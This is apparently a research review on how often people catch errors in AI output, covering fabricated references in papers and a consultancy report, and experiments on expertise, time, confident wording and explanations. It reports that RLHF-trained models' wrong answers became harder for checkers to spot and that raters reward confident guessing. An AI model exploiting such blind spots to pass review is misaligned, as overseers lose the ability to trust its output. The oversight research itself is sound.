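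The rows are not strictly comparable because each team used its own definition of a fabricated reference. Xu's team checked only titles, for example, so it would have accepted a real title with invented authors, which GPTZero counts as fabricated. Most of these figures are probably too low, since the teams confirmed only clear cases.

Audits can also greatly overcount fabricated references. In January 2026, İlter reported that 17% of the references in 50 survey papers on language models could not be traced. The software had read the references from PDF files, where lost spaces made valid identifiers look invented. In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, İlter (2026) repeated the audit using the papers' source files and found only 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%. Eleven of the 13 were in two papers.

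### The chance that an affected paper passes review

The NeurIPS audit found fabricated references in 1.1% of accepted papers, which doesn't mean that reviewers catch about 99% of fabricated references. The miss rate is the share of reviewed papers with fabricated references in which reviewers missed the problem. To calculate it, we also need to know how many papers with fabricated references the conference rejected.

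NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of its 21,575 submissions (24.5%). If 1.1% of all accepted papers are affected, that is about 58 papers. The audit did not cover the 16,285 rejected papers, so the table below uses three different assumptions about them.

| Fabricated references among rejected papers | Affected papers submitted | Share of these accepted | Implied hit rate per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| As common as among accepted papers | 236 | 24.5% | 0% |
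| Twice as common | 414 | 14.0% | 17% |
| 4.5 times as common | 860 | 6.7% | 35% |

In the top row, papers with fabricated references were accepted at the same rate as the others. In the second row, they were accepted 57% as often (14.0 divided by 24.5). If three reviewers read each paper independently, and any reviewer who noticed the problem could get the paper rejected, each missed it with probability 0.83, because 0.83³ is about 0.57.

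The last column also assumes that affected papers were otherwise as good as the rest. Authors who don't check their references may be careless about other things too. If so, reviewers rejected some of these papers for other reasons, and the true hit rates are lower. The 1.1% cancels out of the calculation, so the two right-hand columns would be the same if the audit had found ten times as many affected papers. The NeurIPS result is therefore almost no evidence of how often reviewers notice a fabricated reference.

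The evidence about rejected papers is indirect. GPTZero also found more than 50 fabricated references in papers under review for ICLR 2026, another large machine-learning conference. Ansari notes that reviewers had given some of these papers average ratings of 8 out of 10. Sakai and colleagues found that 24% of the publicly available submissions from the review round for EMNLP 2025 contained references their software could not match, compared with 19% of the papers at the conference. The difference suggests that review filtered out some papers with fabricated references, but most such flags were false alarms, and fewer than a fifth of the submissions were public.

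### Preprints before and after screening

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, had data on rejected papers, which the NeurIPS audit lacks. They examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, most of them preprints, which authors post online before journal review. They measured how far the share of references that software could not match had risen above its level before ChatGPT, and attributed the excess to language models. They did not try to classify each reference, because software also fails to match some real ones. They estimate that there were about 147,000 fabricated references in 2025.

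Volunteer moderators, helped by screening software, decide which papers the preprint site arXiv will host. Zhao's team obtained 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected. By August 2025, fabricated references were 4.5 times as common in rejected manuscripts as in accepted ones (the last row of the NeurIPS table is based on this comparison). Even so, the team estimates that 78.8% of nonexistent references passed moderation. Moderators do not set out to check references, so they probably rejected the papers containing the rest for other faults.

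The team also checked the journal versions of 2,241 biology preprints that contained unmatched references. Of the fabricated references in the preprints, 85.3% were still in the journal versions.

This is the closest figure we have to a miss rate for journal review, and it covers authors, reviewers, editors and copy-editors together. It excludes rejected papers. Journals may have rejected some of these because a reviewer spotted a fake reference, which would make the true miss rate lower. But authors may have cut some of the missing 14.7% to shorten the text, without anyone noticing that they were fabricated, which would make it higher.

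### Whether anyone is supposed to check

Reviewers can fairly say that nobody asks them to verify references. A paper may have 30 to 50 references, and reviewers spend their limited time on the methods and results. When Xu and colleagues surveyed 94 researchers, 91.5% held authors mainly responsible for the accuracy of references and 3.2% held reviewers responsible. Of the 30 who answered as reviewers, 76.7% said they did not check references thoroughly, and 80% had never suspected a fake one.

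Fabricated references therefore pass review mostly because the process fails, as it did with the lawyers who never looked up their cases. Anyone who read the reference list attentively would notice an author listed as "Firstname Lastname".

Checking references does not always catch a fabricated one either. Topaz said in the same interview that he began his audit after an AI chat tool added a citation of a nonexistent paper to a commentary he had asked it to polish. He studies AI and knew the risk, so he had checked every reference, but he missed the fake one, and a journal editor queried it.

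A quick check can seem to confirm a fabricated reference. One of the NeurIPS references has a valid arXiv number that belongs to a different paper, so a reviewer who clicked the link and saw a real paper might have looked no further. Two of the fabrications that İlter found are even harder to catch, because each gives the correct number for the real paper it distorts and only the authors, title or venue are wrong.

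Searching for the title can also mislead. Google Scholar builds some of its entries from other papers' reference lists, and Sakai and colleagues found an entry there for a paper ACL never published, on attacking language models. An author may have copied such a reference from Google Scholar without using AI.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the computer system that automatically penalises jobseekers, for example by pausing their welfare payments. The contract was worth A$439,000, according to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI*. DEWR accepted Deloitte's report, dated 4 July 2025, and published it that month.

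The errors came to light because Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, read the report. He found more than a dozen fabricated items attributed to his colleagues, Accounting Times reports. A journalist at the *Australian Financial Review* put his concerns to the department. Emails later released by DEWR show that the journalist asked specifically about a book on the welfare agency Centrelink, which was attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford and cited with a publisher and page numbers. On 27 August, DEWR forwarded Deloitte a second query from the journalist, about the court cases Deloitte had cited.

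The fabrications included a quotation attributed to a Federal Court judgment, according to RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025), which reproduces the newspaper's article. GPTZero later checked the 141 citations in Deloitte's report and classed 19 as fabricated.

The department replaced the report with a version dated 26 September. Its web page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review Final Report* (DEWR, 2025) describes "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes", but RealKM counts more than a dozen deleted references and footnotes and a rewritten reference list. The new version also disclosed that Deloitte had used OpenAI's GPT-4o on a system the department licensed and hosted (VT News' *Deloitte to Repay Final Instalment Over AI Errors*). Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. Ansari puts that instalment at A$98,000, a little over a fifth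 of the contract.

The government said that the changes did not affect Deloitte's recommendations, according to The Nightly's *Law lecturer Christopher Rudge slams Deloitte's government-funded report written with AI*. That may be true, since much of the review concerned how the software worked. If so, the invented sources never supported the recommendations, which may be why nobody who approved the report felt a need to read them. Rudge had an advantage over those people because he knew his colleagues' work and could recognise a nonexistent book without looking it up.

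### Automatic checks before publication

Some conferences now search for fabricated references before they publish. In 2026, the organisers of ACL ran final checks on accepted papers and found more than 100 that cited nonexistent work. Reviewers had caught many others earlier. ACL announced that it would reject the affected papers and later decided that they must go through the normal resubmission process. An audit publicly revealed that 105 papers in the two main tracks of EMNLP 2025 had appeared with fabricated references.

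ACL's checks stopped papers that reviewers had approved, so they improved on peer review alone. The number of papers stopped doesn't show how many papers with fabricated references remain in the proceedings. Measuring that would take an independent audit like Sakai's.

ICLR rejects papers that make extensive use of language models without disclosing it, and names fabricated references as a common result of careless use. GPTZero says it is now working with ICLR's organisers to check future submissions. Policies alone may do little to prevent fabricated references. Shmatko and colleagues point out that NeurIPS already treated them as grounds for rejection in 2025. At SIGCSE, a computing education conference, confirmed fabricated references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026, according to *Testing Our Foundations* (2026).

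People still have to sort out the false alarms from automatic checks. Of the 2,950 papers that Sakai's software flagged, only 10% contained a fabricated reference. The proportion was 77% among papers with four or more flagged references, so organisers could save time by starting with those. But a conference that ignored papers with only one or two flags would miss about two thirds of the papers with fabricated references.

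The software can also miss convincing fake references. İlter added an automatic comparison of author names to catch references that combine parts of real papers, but it flagged only two of the nine. He found the other seven by reading the entries.

As with court decisions, confirming that a source exists does not show that it supports the claim. Aaron Tay, a university librarian in Singapore, reports that specialised academic search tools, which retrieve real papers before citing them, almost never invent references but may still cite a paper for a claim it does not support. Zhao and colleagues believe this error is already more common than invented references, but their audit could not count such cases.

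## How expertise, time and wording change the detection rate

To judge whether a real source supports a claim, a checker has to know something about the subject, have time to read the source, and not be swayed by how confident the claim sounds. The existing experiments and records differ on all three at once. OpenAI's contractors and Biro's physicians, for example, differed in what they knew, how much time they had and what kind of text they checked. To measure how much each factor matters, researchers have to change one and keep the others the same, and few have done that cleanly.

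### Hard questions and hard checks

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested whether people who were mostly not experts could catch models' mistakes, at least on easy questions. Participants saw models' answers and marked each one as correct, incorrect or evasive, or said they were unsure. The questions covered addition, anagrams, geography, science and tasks such as reformatting a list. The researchers used a separate survey to rate each question's difficulty from 0 to 100, where 60 means people expect about 60% of others to fail.

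Zhou and colleagues found that participants approved too many wrong answers to be safe, except on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams. The models made more mistakes on harder questions, but participants did not reject more answers, even though they could tell the questions were hard. The number of missed mistakes then rises quickly. For example, someone who rejects 20 of every 100 answers misses at least 10 mistakes if 30 answers are wrong and at least 50 if 70 are wrong.

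Anagrams did well because a solution is much easier to check than to find. The anagram "ngiotuq" has a difficulty of about 50, but anyone can check the answer "quoting" by matching the letters. Naming the largest city within 98 kilometres of Altea, Spain, has a difficulty of about 93, and a reader who doesn't already know the answer can't tell from a city's name whether it is right.

The models in this experiment date from 2020 to 2023, and current ones make far fewer mistakes on such questions. The result about people is probably less outdated, since checking the name of a city is no easier when a better model wrote it.

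### Knowing the subject

People who don't know a subject can add little to a model's answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people multiple-choice questions from fields such as science and the humanities, along with a model's answer and explanation, and asked them to choose an answer. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. With GPT-3.5, they were right 51% of the time, compared with 52% for the model alone. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

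The clearest comparison of novices and experts is the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Experience made little difference to the radiologists' accuracy when the AI's suggestion was correct. Wrong suggestions made both novices and experts less accurate, but affected the experts less.

Krichevsky's three doctors also judged the same chatbot answers, but with only one doctor at each level of experience and no gold labels, their results are weak evidence about the effect of expertise.

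*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found a wide gap between ordinary and careful checkers. Several language models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Crowdworkers marked the errors in each text, and the researchers checked a subset themselves. The crowdworkers reported factual errors in 4.3% of the models' ordinary responses, while the researchers reported them in 20.3%. Even if all the crowdworkers' reports were right, they caught only about a fifth of the errors.

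Hosking and colleagues call their own labels "expert", but they are language model researchers, and the texts were about household tasks, products and the news. Their advantage over the crowdworkers probably came from care and time as much as knowledge. The crowdworkers had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The job paid £0.60 for two responses, at a median rate of over £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes on both, while also looking for six other kinds of error.

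The researchers may also have widened the gap by using the most common verdict on each response, which discards errors that only a minority of crowdworkers noticed. A majority vote can miss more errors than the average voter does, as with the students who sorted blood cells.

### Knowing the particular work, and knowing AI

Familiarity with a piece of work can affect detection even among people who know its subject. Oertel's participants all knew Java, but they missed more of the planted changes in unfamiliar code than in code they had just built with a model.

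People may not notice how much familiarity they lose by using a model. Only 36% of participants in a study by Oertel and colleagues said they understood their self-written code better than the code they had produced with the model. The others either had no gap in understanding or did not notice one. Among students who had worked with deliberately faulty AI code in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), about 64% agreed that they understood self-written code better than AI-generated code, and fewer than 6% disagreed. The results may differ because Oertel's participants had helped produce the code, while the students were judging code the AI had already finished.

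There is much less evidence that familiarity with AI helps people find errors. The frequent chatbot users in Russell's study were excellent at recognising machine-written articles, but they were not asked whether the articles were true. The physicians in Pakistan who had been trained in AI still did worse when the model's advice was wrong. Neither experiment gave the same wrong claims to people who knew AI well and people who did not, to compare how many each group caught.

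### Learning to program with an assistant

Many programmers now learn new tools with an AI assistant. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether this makes them less able to find errors. They recruited 52 programmers who had used Python for more than a year but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once.

Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio and were told to work as fast as possible. A randomly chosen half had an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write correct solutions to both tasks. They all then took a quiz on Trio without AI. It covered finding errors, reading code and understanding concepts.

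Anthropic, whose fellowship programme included the research, reports that the group with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. A gap that large would be unlikely if the assistant made no difference (p = 0.01). The group with the assistant finished about two minutes faster on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The gap was largest on the debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin suggest this is because people without the assistant ran into more errors and learned from fixing them. They had not planned to compare question types, so this result is less certain than the overall one. People without the assistant scored higher at every level of programming experience, so general experience did not make up for missing the chance to learn this library. However, only four participants had less than four years of experience.

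The researchers also watched recordings of how people used the assistant and sorted most of them into six groups.

| How participants used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
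| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

People who asked the assistant for explanations did about as well as those who had no assistant. But participants chose how to use it, and people curious enough to ask how the code works might have scored well anyway. The groups were also very small.

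The trial measured what people learned about a new library in about half an hour, using a quiz straight afterwards. It doesn't show that experienced programmers lose skills they already have. Participants also didn't have to approve or reject a model's code in the quiz, so the results don't include a hit rate.

Coding agents need fewer instructions, so they may give programmers even less to learn from. Oertel and colleagues describe an experiment by Balepur's team in which 54 students built a website. Those who used a coding agent did substantially worse on questions about their own code than those who used a chatbot.

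### Confident wording

Hosking and colleagues tested tone by adding an instruction to the model's prompt that told it to answer either cautiously, as if it were unfamiliar with the topic, or assertively, as if it were very knowledgeable. Crowdworkers saw only the responses, not the instruction.

| Tone the model was told to use | Factual errors, according to crowdworkers | Factual errors, according to the researchers | Highest hit rate these figures allow |
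|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The last column is the crowdworkers' figure divided by the researchers', so it counts every error the crowdworkers reported as real. Crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive responses, where the researchers found the most.

The researchers' figures come from few responses. The percentages match 6 errors in 48 cautious responses, 12 in 59 ordinary ones and 14 in 57 assertive ones, so the ordinary and assertive responses may have been equally accurate. The crowdworkers' figures come from about five times as many responses, and the crowdworkers reported about half as many errors in the assertive responses as in the ordinary ones, with no sign that the assertive ones were more accurate.

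The hidden instruction changed the content as well as the tone, because cautious responses were shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. A cleaner test would word the same false statement both cautiously and confidently. Sophisticated vocabulary mattered less than confidence, as crowdworkers reported similar numbers of factual errors whether the model used simple or technical language.

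People's overall impression of a response can also affect how they judge its facts. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes paired responses with questions they did not answer. Crowdworkers correctly called these responses irrelevant, but also reported more factual errors in them, even though their facts were no less accurate.

Confidence probably matters for RLHF too. Crowdworkers' ratings of a response's assertiveness correlated strongly with their ratings of its quality (0.68). Some of this may be because good answers sound confident. But factual errors lowered the quality ratings much less than refusals to answer did, so training a model on such ratings would tend to reward confident guessing.

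### Longer explanations

Steyvers and colleagues varied both the length of an explanation and how certain it sounded. They had models begin with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and then give a long explanation, a short one or none. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was right.

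People were more confident in answers that claimed more certainty and in answers with longer explanations. But the longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this ability as the chance that a participant rated a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. Participants scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the data favoured length making no difference by about four to one.

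In signal detection terms, greater length made people less willing to call an answer wrong but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A checker affected this way would miss more errors and raise fewer false alarms.

With the models' ordinary explanations, participants scored about 0.59 (a d′ of only 0.3) at telling right answers from wrong ones, while the models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78. The probabilities therefore contained some information about which answers were doubtful that the explanations did not convey. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers did not improve, because knowing that an answer is doubtful does not provide a better one.

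The effect of an explanation's length is hard to separate from the effort of reading it. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), an experiment in which people judged model answers of different lengths, acknowledges that longer answers also took more time to read. Steyvers's experiments have the same problem, so readers may trust a long explanation because of its content or because reading it felt like checking it.

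### Explanations that are wrong

A good explanation helps people check an answer as long as the answer is right. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowdworkers to decide whether claims were true or false. Other people had written the claims to be deceptive, and half were false. Some participants saw only the claim, while others also saw Wikipedia passages, ChatGPT's verdict with an explanation, or both. Another group saw ChatGPT's arguments for and against the claim.

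ChatGPT judged 78% of the claims correctly. When it was right, participants who saw its verdict and explanation were 87% accurate, compared with 61% for those who saw only the claim. When it was wrong, the figures were 35% and 49%.

Counting every disagreement with ChatGPT's verdict as a flag converts these results into hit rates and false alarm rates. Not every group saw that verdict, but the calculation puts all groups on one scale.

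| What participants saw with the claim | Disagreed when ChatGPT was wrong (hit rate) | Disagreed when ChatGPT was right (false alarm rate) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49% | 39% | 0.3 |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 35% | 13% | 0.7 |
| ChatGPT's arguments for and against | 56% | 27% | 0.8 |
| Wikipedia passages | 54% | 21% | 0.9 |
| Passages and ChatGPT's explanation | 43% | 13% | 1.0 |

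Arguments on both sides made people much more willing to disagree with ChatGPT, but hardly better at knowing when to. People caught more of its mistakes but also rejected more of its correct verdicts. The passages seem to have helped slightly more, though each group had only 16 people, so small differences in d′ are weak evidence.

Participants who correctly rejected an explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself, which was the reason for about 41% of correct rejections. For example, ChatGPT rejected a claim that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then wrote that he had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. Wen and colleagues found that their model's arguments became more consistent after RLHF, so training may remove the contradictions that readers without specialist knowledge most depend on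 to detect errors.

### Time and effort

Si and colleagues set no time limit. Participants took about one minute per claim with an explanation and two and a half minutes with the passages, and were almost equally accurate overall (74% and 73%). Across the whole experiment, people who took longer were hardly more accurate (a correlation of 0.1), and among those who saw only ChatGPT's explanation, people who took longer tended to be less accurate. But people slow down when they are confused, so these correlations don't show whether a rushed checker would do better with more time.

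The judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) could also take as long as they liked. Each had to choose between two answers to a question about a short story they were not allowed to read. A consultant who had read the story argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, and could show the judge short quotations. After each exchange, the judge could stop or continue, but continuing slightly lowered their score.

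When GPT-4 was the consultant and argued for the wrong answer, Michael's judges believed it only 13% of the time. Wen's readers, who had three minutes, approved wrong answers much more often, even before RLHF. Extra time may not explain the whole difference, because Michael's judges could also question the consultant and knew that it would be wrong half of the time. GPT-4 was also bad at defending assigned answers, and judges were suspicious enough to reject 26% of its correct ones.

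Human consultants deceived the judges 40% of the time, though the judges were again free to continue. In 52% of their mistakes with these consultants, the judges failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant, and they stopped after a single round in only 8%. More time therefore helps only if the checker can use it to reach the evidence.

The questions in this experiment came from a collection in which a question counts as hard if most readers with 45 seconds to answer got it wrong. By definition, then, those readers were right less than half of the time on the hard questions. Readers with no limit were right 89% of the time, but the way hard questions were chosen can make the effect of time look larger than it is. Both groups were also answering the questions themselves and had no AI output to check.

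A time limit can also make people who work slowly look unable to do a task. In a pilot for Shen and Tamkin's trial, 90% of the programmers with an AI assistant finished both tasks within 35 minutes, compared with 60% of those without one. Recordings showed that several programmers in the second group had lost time on details of Python unrelated to Trio, so the researchers added hints about these details before the main trial.

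In error detection, a tool's measured benefit can depend on the time limit. Suppose everyone in a group would find a bug, half of them after 8 minutes and half after 12. With a 10-minute limit, the group's hit rate is 50%, and a tool that saves each person 3 minutes would raise it to 100%. With a 15-minute limit, everyone would find the bug with or without the tool, so it would seem to make no difference.

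Researchers also choose tasks to suit the time available. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave 30 programmers faulty code from Codex to correct. The researchers chose puzzles from a practice website that were easy enough to finish in about ten minutes. Wen's students also had ten minutes, but their puzzles were difficult, so they had much less time to spare.

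Vasconcelos and colleagues tested whether highlighting doubtful parts of the code would help programmers. Programmers worked faster when the highlights marked the code people were most likely to edit. Highlighting the parts to which Codex had assigned the lowest probability gave no benefit, partly because a low probability can reflect a harmless choice, such as what to name a function. The useful highlights are hard to reproduce in practice because the researchers based them on the edits of nine programmers who had already corrected the same code.

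Another way to reduce the effort is to ask people about the program's behaviour before they read the code. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a function that should recognise two lowercase words joined by an underscore. The system asks the programmer whether "aa_bb_cc" should count, and if the answer is no, it discards every suggested program that accepts it. In a study with 15 programmers, those using the system were more likely to judge AI-generated code correctly and reported less mental effort. Some of the improvement may have come from discarding programs, which left people with better code to judge.

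### Miss rates side by side

The table brings together the main miss rates for people checking AI output. A dash means that there is no comparable figure for time.

| Study | Checkers | Time per item | Material | Kind of error | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchner and colleagues | 75 contractors | 45 seconds at most | Solutions to school mathematics problems | Natural | Not reported separately |
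| Si and colleagues | 16 crowdworkers | About 1 minute, no limit | ChatGPT's verdicts on factual claims, with explanations | Natural | 65% |
| Wen and colleagues | 35 readers | 3 minutes at most | Answers about a long passage | Natural | 41% before RLHF, 65% after |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 students | 10 minutes at most | Python programs | Natural | 30% before RLHF, 48% after |
| Michael and colleagues | Judges, mostly student debaters | As long as they chose | GPT-4's arguments for one of two answers | Wrong on instruction | 13% |
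| Oertel and colleagues | 35 programmers | A few minutes | Short Java methods | Planted | 20% in code built with a model, 33% in unfamiliar code |
| McAleese and colleagues | OpenAI's contractors | 50 minutes (median) | ChatGPT's code | Planted and screened for difficulty | About 75% |
| Kabir and colleagues | Programmers | — | ChatGPT's answers to programming questions | Natural | 39% |
| Biro and colleagues | 20 physicians | — | Drafts of replies to patients | Planted | About 67% |

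Two figures in the same row are the safest to compare, because the task and scoring method were the same. Examples are Wen's figures before and after RLHF, and Oertel's for familiar and unfamiliar code. The rows for Si's crowdworkers and Wen's readers are loosely comparable, since both groups chose between two verdicts and had little specialist knowledge.

Miss rates in rows where people gave a verdict can't be compared directly with those in rows where they had to find a particular error, because lucky guesses lower the miss rate only for verdicts. If Wen's readers either recognised an error or tossed a coin, their 41% miss rate means they recognised 18% of the errors and guessed on the other 82%, missing half of those. OpenAI's contractors found about 25% of the hidden bugs, so they may have recognised a larger share of errors than Wen's readers, even though their miss rate was much higher.

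The table can't be used to work out how review time affects detection. It has no miss rate for 45-second reviews, because Kirchner and colleagues reported only overall accuracy. Taken as a trend, the other two miss rates, 30% at ten minutes and 75% at 50 minutes, would suggest that longer reviews make people worse at detecting errors.

The times also measure different things. Wen and colleagues imposed a ten-minute limit, while OpenAI's contractors typically chose to spend 50 minutes. Each team set the difficulty of its own tasks, and 45 seconds on a school mathematics problem may be less rushed than ten minutes on a hard programming puzzle. Even with the same ten-minute limit, Wen's students missed more errors in programs from the model trained with RLHF.

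To measure how the detection rate changes with time, researchers would have to give the same outputs to similar people and randomly assign each person a time limit. They would also need the false alarm rate at every limit. Someone who runs out of time may approve everything and miss every error, or reject everything and miss none, so the miss rate alone wouldn't show how well people distinguish flawed outputs from correct ones.
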